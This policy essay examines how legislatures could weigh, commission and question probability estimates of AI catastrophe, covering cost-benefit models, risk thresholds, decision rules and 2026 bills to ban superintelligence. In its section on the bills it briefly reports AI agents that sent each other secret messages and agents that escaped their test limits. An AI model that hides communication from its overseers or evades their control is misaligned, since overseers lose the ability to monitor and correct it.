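Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply standard US cost-benefit analysis to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year programme that includes vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of such a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit as follows:

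1. The reduction saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of this would go to Americans alive today. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

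The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is their own judgement. They put the baseline risk at about 1.85% over the decade, so this assumes a proportional reduction of about 5%. If the true reduction is below 0.06 points, the programme costs more than it is worth on their cautious assumptions. The AI part is much easier to justify, because it costs at most $10 billion and would pay for itself if it reduced the risk by 0.0015 points.

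Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave out the value of future generations. They argue that counting every potential future person "overshoots", because it would also justify drastic cuts to pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. Voters would reject such a policy, and the programme passes a cost-benefit test without counting future generations.

The economist Charles Jones reaches much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a 1% risk of extinction over the next ten years. He assumes that no amount of money could remove more than half of that risk, and that spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. If each life is valued at $10 million and future generations are given no weight, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower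 the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times, drawing the risk at random from 0 to 2% and varying the other assumptions just as widely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the remaining third, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These results depend heavily on how much safety a dollar buys. With US GDP at about $28 trillion, Jones's main assumptions imply that $10 billion would cut the risk by roughly 0.012%, about an eightieth of the 1% assumed in the worked example, and that $1 trillion would cut it by about 1.2%. This explains why the superforecasters' estimate justifies the $10 billion measure in the worked example but no spending in Jones's model. Spread evenly to 2100, their 0.38% is about 0.05% per decade, and Jones finds that the best level of spending is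 zero even at 0.1%. A committee could learn more from finding out which safety projects work than from another survey of the total risk.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction. That figure is for eliminating the risk completely, which no bill can guarantee.

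### The benefits a bill could delay

A bill that slows AI may also delay cures and economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking if AI raised consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer, and on whether AI also helps them live longer.

| Value of each doubling of income | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Largest acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
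|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last doubling | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because they are the same kind of benefit as the lives at stake, whereas people who are already rich gain little from more income. But the model compares using AI with never using it. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension* adds two options, pausing to work on safety and growing without advanced AI, and both weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Most bills would delay or restrict AI rather than ban it forever, so they usually put only a few years of its benefits at stake.

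The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that even a few years of delay matter, because about 170,000 people die every day and a superintelligence might cure ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left and would have 1,400 if the technology succeeded. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

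In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The 97% figure certainly shouldn't guide a legislature. It comes from treating a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40 years, a gamble that few voters would take for themselves or their children. Bostrom's more detailed versions of the calculation add discounting, safety progress and a declining value for extra years. The basic point about deaths during a delay is sound, but its importance depends on how likely AI is to extend lives, which is as uncertain as the risk of catastrophe.

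### Tolerable-risk limits from other industries

A legislature could set a maximum risk instead of weighing costs and benefits for each decision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. In lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kadak (2008) translates this into five early deaths per ten million people per year. In aviation, the US limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing is one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

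If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 0.005% a year, roughly 100 times the nuclear goal for early deaths. Hubinger's figure is about 20,000 times the goal. Almost any published estimate for this century would therefore fail to meet the nuclear goal, including those people usually call reassuring.

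Regulators don't treat such numbers as fixed, however. The NRC calls its own "goals", not limits. Countries also set different targets for the same technology. *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* lists a target for reactor core damage of once in 10,000 years in the United States and Japan, and once in 100,000 years in France and Canada.

The more serious difficulty is showing that an AI system meets the limit. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* finds that in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, governments commonly set the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. Engineers can usually do this with years or decades of failure data and detailed models of what causes accidents. AI companies have benchmarks instead, as MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) observes. No company could currently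 prove that its system has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. A law that required such proof would therefore amount to a ban, and members should vote for it only if they want one.

A fixed limit also ignores what people gain from taking the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on particle colliders, accepts that a limit far below one in a quadrillion per year might be too strict under cost-benefit analysis. But it adds that a risk can be worth taking without being negligible, a distinction that AI companies could easily blur in their testimony.

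Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) takes costs into account without requiring the benefits to exceed them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes three regions of risk, a scheme first developed for nuclear power. Some risks are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them, and some are low enough to need little further action. In between, a company must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that this judgement should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". If a legislature took "grossly disproportionate" to mean a cost of more than ten times the benefit, the $1 trillion measure would pass at a baseline of 0.3% instead of 3%, and the superforecasters' estimate would be just high enough.

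### Deciding when nobody trusts the probabilities

Members who find all the estimates unconvincing still have to vote. The precautionary approach is to forbid a technology until its developers show it is safe. This makes sense when a mistake would be permanent and waiting does little harm. The objection is that a ban can also lead to deaths, if AI would have cured diseases or helped prevent a pandemic. A rule against anything not shown to be safe would then forbid the ban as well as the technology.

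Another option is minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in that situation. The table gives invented losses, in trillions of dollars, for three policies.

| Policy | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Licences | 40 | 1 | 30 |
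| Ban | 10 | 20 | 20 |

If the committee chooses the option whose worst mistake costs least, it should choose the ban, because banning AI that is actually safe would cost $20 trillion, less than the worst mistake under licences. If that ban would cost $40 trillion instead, the rule favours licences. The rule doesn't use the probability that AI is dangerous, so the result is the same whether that probability is 50% or one in a billion. The result does depend on which scenarios the committee considers serious enough to list, and that choice already involves a judgement of probability.

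Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a third approach, which is to look for measures that do well across all credible estimates. Legislators can use the break-even rule to test for this. If a measure's expected benefits at least cover its costs at the lowest estimate that any committee member finds credible, members can support it without agreeing on the risk.

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 abilities a government might need in an AI crisis, such as restricting a deployed system, without using probabilities. They rated each ability against a range of scenarios and applied several decision rules, including one that favours measures that help in many futures without backfiring and one that favours insurance against the worst cases. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the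 top under almost every rule. If that result holds up, governments could start with those two before settling their disagreements. But the pilot covered only 13 of the 65 abilities the researchers had identified, and they supplied the ratings themselves.

The pilot also shows the weakness of this approach, which is that measures everyone can support may be too weak to prevent the catastrophe some members fear. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only measures that would stop a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios and containing a deployed AI system in 32%.

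Finally, a law can take effect when AI systems reach a specified ability. For example, it might require stronger security once an independent test shows that a system can copy itself to outside computers. Legislators don't have to predict when this will happen, and those who think it never will have little reason to object. But people can disagree about where to set the threshold or whether a system has crossed it. Mengesha and colleagues note that AI companies' voluntary thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a system has crossed one. Abilities can also appear suddenly, so an agency that starts hiring only after a system crosses the threshold may be too late.

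GovAI's *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* argues that limits on risk are more principled than limits on AI abilities, but harder to apply. An AI's ability to copy itself is worrying because it makes a catastrophe more likely, so whoever sets a limit on that ability still needs a rough estimate of how much more likely.

### Pascal's wager

The force of Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about Pascal's wager depends on the size of the probability and on whose lives count. With the same 330 million lives valued at $10 million each, eliminating a one-in-a-billion risk is worth $3.3 million, enough to pay for a small research project. Eliminating a 5% risk is worth $165 trillion.

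A one-in-a-billion risk justifies enormous spending only if the potential loss is vast. If a quadrillion future lives were at stake, each valued at $10 million, removing the risk would be worth $10 trillion. But that figure depends on a probability that nobody can distinguish from one in a trillion, which would lower the value to $10 billion. Opponents could also invent an equally improbable scenario in which the measure itself causes extinction, and the two would cancel out.

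At 5%, neither problem is as serious. The case for acting doesn't depend on counting future generations, and an opponent who says the measure could backfire has to argue that this is substantially probable, not just conceivable. People regularly buy insurance against much smaller risks. Whether anyone has good evidence for the 5% is a separate question.

A bill can still be a wager of this kind if it is very unlikely to work. Suppose the baseline probability of catastrophe is 5%, but the bill has only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. Its sponsor can't defend the bill by citing the 5%, because the chance that the bill makes a difference is still tiny.

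One practical solution is to ignore risks below some minimum. The British government's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out anything it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The superforecasters' estimate works out at about once in 20,000 years, so it would still count. (The assessment also has a two-year horizon, which would exclude most of the AI risk that experts have in mind.)

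The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner has suggested that ordinary people value a life less when the danger to it is smaller, and might demand no compensation at all for minuscule risks. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), about whether a court could stop a particle accelerator that might destroy the Earth, objects to building this into cost-benefit analysis. Such analysis is partly meant to protect decisions from people's irrational reactions to risk, and valuing lives this way gives up that protection.

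### When to wait for more information

Research is valuable to a legislature if it could change the vote. For example, the $1 trillion measure that cuts the risk by 1% is worth $165 billion if the baseline risk is 0.5% and $3.3 trillion if it is 10%. If the two baselines are equally likely, passing the measure now gives an average net benefit of about $730 billion. If a one-year study would reveal the true baseline, members could wait and pass the measure only if the risk is 10%, which would raise the average net benefit to $1.15 trillion. The study is therefore worth about $420 billion before counting its cost and the effects of delay.

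The same study is worth nothing for the $10 billion measure, because both possible baselines are above 0.03% and members would pass the measure whichever baseline is correct.

The harm from delay can outweigh the value of the information. If waiting a year would make the $1 trillion measure more than about 25% less effective, members should pass it immediately, even though they might later regret the cost. Delay could weaken the measure that much if a company releases a model that anyone can download in the meantime, since no law could recall every copy, or if a new agency needs years to become effective. Waiting also has little value if the study is unlikely to settle the question in time, as Irving expects for the most basic debates about AI.

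Postponing AI development helps only if researchers use the extra time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that a rival doesn't catch up. In his scenario, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. A company that put all its computing power into safety research could halve that risk every 2.9 months, so it would need at least 17.2 months to meet the ceiling, which is longer than the one-year limit.

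Development at full speed takes 18 months, so with the extra year the company has 30 months. It could therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan took the scenario's figures from the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If research is much less productive, the regulator must accept more risk or a longer delay.

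Bostrom finds that waiting is most worthwhile when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short delay is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting gains little. But if the risk is extremely high and research can't reduce it, then in his model it is best never to launch. Gan adds that the danger from systems already in use continues during a pause, for as long as they run.

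Members can fund research and give an agency staff and legal powers now, and postpone the most expensive restrictions until there is better evidence. These early steps cost money even if the danger proves small, but they shorten the delay between learning that a restriction is necessary and being able to enforce it.

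## How a legislature could commission, question and record estimates

In September 2026, legislators in London and Washington had to respond to warnings about AI without an agreed way to collect, test or record probability estimates. Their speeches, letters and bills made little use of such estimates.

### How legislators used the estimates in 2026

Two bills to ban superintelligence appeared that month, neither in response to Hubinger's 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on September 3, five days before Hubinger's post. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, bases its case on recent incidents, such as OpenAI's agents sending each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and gives no probability of catastrophe. Incidents had also prompted British MPs to act. The Commons Science,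 Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a September 4 letter to the minister for AI, begins with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test limits in July.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on September 8, the day of Coxon's thread. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Sobel told the Commons that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control". His claim is about missing knowledge, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both agree with it.

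Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that on September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled a second reading for November 13, but bills from individual members rarely become law without government support. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who regard superintelligence as a threat to national security.

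Sanders invited senators to a private briefing on September 16 with Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. His invitation, quoted in Curi's *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (2026), pointed to Coxon's post, which contained no probability. The briefing was to last an hour, or about 20 minutes per expert including questions. Privacy may help senators admit what they don't understand, but it also prevents the public from checking which figures the senators heard and whether anyone challenged those figures. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill a week later (PBS News, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

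Even when expert opinion reaches the official record, it often appears without numbers. In a February speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders said Hinton and others had told him of "a real chance" that humans could lose control to AI. Hinton's published estimate is a 10–20% chance of extinction within three decades, so the speech omitted his number and described a different event. Sanders used precise figures elsewhere in the speech, including a forecast that automation could replace 47% of truck drivers within a decade.

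British ministers and peers have been just as vague. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, the government spokesman Lord Leong told the Lords that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030". That would be true even if only two experts in a thousand thought it barely possible. In a question recorded in Hansard on January 8, Lord Fairfax quoted a similarly vague warning from the head of MI5 about AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

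Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's thread, but Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, found that they had little more than the beginnings of a plan. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican leaders showed no sign of urgency. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, described OpenAI-backed bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The member favoured a select committee on AI because its staff could "do that work for me". With a standing process for collecting estimates, such a member would not have to accept or dismiss a number without an explanation.

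### Laws that need no probability

A statute can avoid the dispute over probabilities by naming the harm it is meant to prevent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

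New York's legislature used a similar term, "critical harm", when it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The table compares the two laws with the two bills against superintelligence.

| Law or bill | What it defines | Threshold | Standard of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
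| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Critical harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | "Unreasonable" |
| Sobel bill, in ControlAI's draft | Superintelligence | AI able to damage national security by overcoming the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police | "Substantial", for recklessness |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | None |

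When a law uses words like "material" and "substantial", a company, a regulator or a court has to settle the question of probability later. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* partly answers it in advance. Under the draft, a developer commits a crime by recklessly disregarding a substantial risk of helping to create superintelligence. The court presumes that such a risk exists if the developer's work has materially improved an AI system's ability in certain areas, such as hacking or manipulating people. Prosecutors can measure those abilities, so they don't need an expert to estimate the chance of superintelligence. But the presumption applies equally whether an improvement brings superintelligence much closer or hardly at all.

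Defining the danger by ability is also difficult. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that can "easily be modified" to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own descriptions, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The objection is strong because "a broad range" has no agreed minimum and current models already match skilled people at many tasks. A legislature that defines the danger this way to avoid arguing about probabilities may still have to argue about the definition, though courts have much more practice with definitions than with probabilities.

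Statutory definitions also give experts well-specified events to forecast. LEAP's smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, resembles the one in California's law, but California also counts serious injuries, sets the financial threshold at $1 billion and restricts the causes. If a committee wants to know how often events are likely to cross a law's threshold, it should use the law's wording in the question.

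### What existing institutions could contribute

The IPCC's main advantage is that governments accept its conclusions in public. Their delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts the full report. Ministers will find it hard to dismiss a sentence that their own officials approved. The same process for AI would give opposing parties a common text.

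Governments can also use this process to remove findings they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they cut charts of emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions, although the full report kept them. Line-by-line approval of the summary doesn't protect the rest of the report from mistakes. A chapter of the 2007 assessment gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, a claim the IPCC withdrew in 2010. Each assessment takes years, and AI estimates can become outdated within months, so a legislature would do better to publish the reasoning behind its estimates, as the IPCC does, but on a shorter timetable.

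Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of the government's classified risk assessment. It rates different dangers on the same scales of likelihood and impact, which would let members compare AI with pandemics and floods. But planners can correctly rank a danger as serious and still prepare for the wrong version of it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for spread by people without symptoms, which was central to COVID-19. They also note that the register treats AI as a long-term influence on other risks and not as a possible emergency in itself.

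In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the secrecy of the government's risk assessment and its handling of unlikely but severe events. The committee recommended a chief risk officer with a supporting office. Parliament can scrutinise a risk assessment better when members can see how officials reached their figures. But a more open register would still be a government document, and ministers have an interest in how their own preparations appear in it.

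Parliamentary science offices work for the legislature. The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings on current research for both houses. It would be well placed to explain the estimates impartially, but a briefing that only summarises published work will repeat old surveys until someone commissions a new one. The US Congress had a larger body, the Office of Technology Assessment, with a board divided equally between the parties. Its studies often took more than a year, and some members complained that they arrived too late to affect votes. Congress cut off the office's funding in 1995, despite its balanced board.

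A small unit within a science office seems the best choice for collecting estimates of AI risk. It could do this in a few months, record the reasons for each estimate as the IPCC does, and ask about some of the register's other risks for comparison.

### A procedure for a standing panel

The unit could work through the eight steps below for a committee. Some have good evidence behind them, while others are only sensible precautions.

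| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Define each event and its deadline | Good. LEAP's median for the same event varied 125-fold with the deadline and the assumed pace of progress. |
| 2. Choose a mixed panel | Partial. Who takes part affects the answers, but nobody knows which mix is the most accurate about catastrophe. |
| 3. Declare interests | Little. Declarations help members question a witness but don't show how far to adjust an estimate. |
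| 4. Collect private estimates before any discussion | Partial. It prevents early speakers from influencing the first answers, and groups usually beat individuals. |
| 5. Include test questions | Good for similar questions. None for extinction. |
| 6. Report the full spread with reasons | Partial. Exact numbers preserve information that broad categories lose, but the research didn't test legislators. |
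| 7. Ask for forecasts with and without the bill | None on accuracy. Forecasters have done this for COVID-19 policies, but nobody could check the answers. |
| 8. Repeat yearly and publish scores | Good for short-range questions, after several years. |

For the first step, the unit could ask for the probability of three levels of harm: the event defined in the law, a disaster that kills a million people, and human extinction. Each probability should be no higher than the one before, provided the legal definition doesn't exclude some of the larger disasters, and the unit can easily check this. The question should also name someone to decide whether AI "materially contributed" to an event, because lawyers and engineers may disagree afterwards.

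The choice of events can bias the whole exercise. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of FEMA, the US emergency agency. Its planners worked from 15 national scenarios, 12 of them related to terrorism, so their list of necessary abilities leaned towards terrorism. To avoid this, the unit could choose scenarios that cover every combination of a few features announced in advance, such as whether the harm is deliberate.

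A panel of 24 would be manageable. It could consist of eight people who build or test AI systems, eight forecasters with good records, and eight specialists from fields such as public health, cyber defence and emergency planning. The unit should report each group's median separately so that legislators can see how much the choice of experts affects the result.

Panellists should declare any help they had with their answers, as well as their financial and campaign interests. British parliamentarians already disclose some help of this kind voluntarily. Hansard records that Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a debate on an international moratorium in January 2026. In December 2025, the MP who opened a Commons debate on AI safety thanked two people from the campaign group PauseAI for help in preparing for it (Hansard, 2025).

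The test needs questions that will have answers within a year or so. Starting in 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the serious AI incidents reported to it, and the panel could forecast how many are reported. With 20 test questions a year, it would take five years to reach the hundred or so needed to tell skill from luck. If related questions carry only half to two-thirds as much information as unrelated ones, as in the studies Calleo examined, it would take seven and a half to ten years. Until then, the unit should publish the scores but give every panellist equal weight.

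The seventh step is the most useful for a vote and the easiest to get wrong. The same experts have to give both forecasts, because they differ so much about the baseline. Suppose four experts judge a licensing bill:

| Expert | Risk without the bill | Risk with the bill | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 0.45% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 1.9% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| D | 40% | 41% | −2.5% |

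Three of the four experts think the bill would reduce the risk, although their baselines differ 20-fold. The most worried expert thinks it would increase the risk, which members could not tell from the 40% alone. If the unit had asked only A and B about a world without the bill and only C and D about a world with it, the averages would have been 1.25% and 25%, and the bill would have appeared to make catastrophe 20 times as likely.

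Asking "How likely is a catastrophe if the bill passes?" can also make a helpful bill look harmful. Legislatures are more likely to pass AI laws after a frightening incident, so the bill's passage would itself be a sign of danger. Suppose an expert sees a 20% chance of such an incident next year. If it happens, the expert thinks the bill has an 80% chance of passing and the risk of catastrophe without it is 10%. If there is no incident, the bill has a 10% chance of passing and the risk without it is 2%. In either case, the bill would remove a tenth of the risk. The expert would then put the risk of catastrophe at 6.6% if the bill passes and about 2.4% if it fails, even though the bill reduces the risk.

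This expert should answer 6.6% if the bill passes and 2.4% if it fails. Both answers are correct, but comparing them does not show the bill's effect. The unit should instead ask the panel to imagine that a coin toss next week will decide whether the bill becomes law. The same expert would then say 3.24% with the bill and 3.6% without it, which means the expert expects the bill to reduce the risk by a tenth.

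The published list of estimates and reasons should identify each panellist by a code instead of a name. Mengesha and colleagues suggest dividing the work of large expert exercises, so that some people argue each case in words and others turn the arguments into scores on a common scale. That would suit ratings of how well a precaution works, but it is less suitable for probabilities, because the committee wants each panellist's own number.

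Each year the unit should repeat the main questions in the same words, keep the old answers, and ask panellists to explain any large changes. It could also ask the questions again after a major incident. A new committee would then inherit a record of what experts expected and what happened, instead of starting again from newspaper interviews, as it would have to now.

### Objections to a standing panel

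Cost is the weakest objection to commissioning estimates. If 24 panellists each worked 40 hours a year at $150 an hour, their fees would come to $144,000. Three staff at $150,000 each would bring the total to about $600,000. If the estimates had even a one-in-10,000 chance of stopping a worthless $10 billion measure, they would save $1 million on average. Delay is a more serious problem, because members might use an unfinished forecast as an excuse to put off a vote. A fixed publication date and a rule that bills don't have to wait for the panel would both help.

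A number in a parliamentary report also looks more reliable than the same number on X, even if the expert behind it is guessing. This extends Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, and a better procedure can't fully answer it. To avoid making the problem worse, the unit should write "half the panel gave estimates above 3%", never "the risk is 3%". If the estimates range from one in a million to 50%, the unit should tell the committee that the panel can't settle the question.

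Some advocacy groups and companies will try to influence who sits on the panel. ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, published the MPs' letter and supported Lord Hunt, all openly. AI companies have more money than ControlAI and at least as much at stake, and they employ many of the people who understand the newest systems. Fixed terms and cross-party approval of appointments would make the panel harder for any one interest to control. Reporting a separate median for each group would also help, because a lobby that filled one group with its allies couldn't change the results of the other two. These measures wouldn't remove a bias that all three groups share.

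The last objection is that experts could make decisions that belong to elected members. A panel can estimate how far a licensing law would reduce a risk, but it has no special authority on how much freedom or prosperity people should give up for that reduction. The panel should therefore not recommend how to vote, and members shouldn't be able to use its estimates to avoid responsibility for their decisions. When a committee reports on a bill, it could state which range of estimates it relied on, why, and how cautious it chose to be.

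ControlAI's draft has a useful model for such a statement. Before making rules for AI developers, the minister would have to explain to Parliament which dangers the rules address, how each precaution would reduce them, and why the rules restrict no more than necessary. The minister would have to review this explanation at least every six months. The explanation would not have to include probabilities, but a legislature could require the panel's full range of estimates to appear alongside it.

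### Questions for a witness who gives a probability

Most committees will hear from a witness before they have a panel. When Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took evidence from Roman Yampolskiy, whose estimate of 99.99% is among the highest published, it introduced him by citing his professorship, books and more than 300 scholarly works. That record shows he knows the field, but credentials are weak evidence that someone's estimates are well calibrated.

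Members also should not treat a witness's poor performance as evidence that catastrophe is unlikely. In Lohn's terms, showing that an estimate is careless takes away evidence for catastrophe without adding evidence against it.

These questions work equally well for a witness who says 50% and one who says 0.01%:

1. What exactly would happen, to how many people, and by what date?
2. What does your figure assume about the pace of AI progress and about new laws?
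3. Would you bet at those odds, or is the number a way of saying that you don't know? (Axios notes that 10% can be shorthand for "enormous uncertainty" inside an AI lab.)
4. What is the best evidence that this will happen, and what is the best evidence that it won't?
5. Which step on the way to catastrophe are you least sure about?
6. What was your estimate two years ago, and what changed it?
7. What could happen in the next two years that would make you halve your estimate, or double it?
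8. Which of your earlier forecasts can we check?
9. How much would this bill change your figure, and how could it make things worse?
10. Who pays you, and who helped you prepare this evidence?
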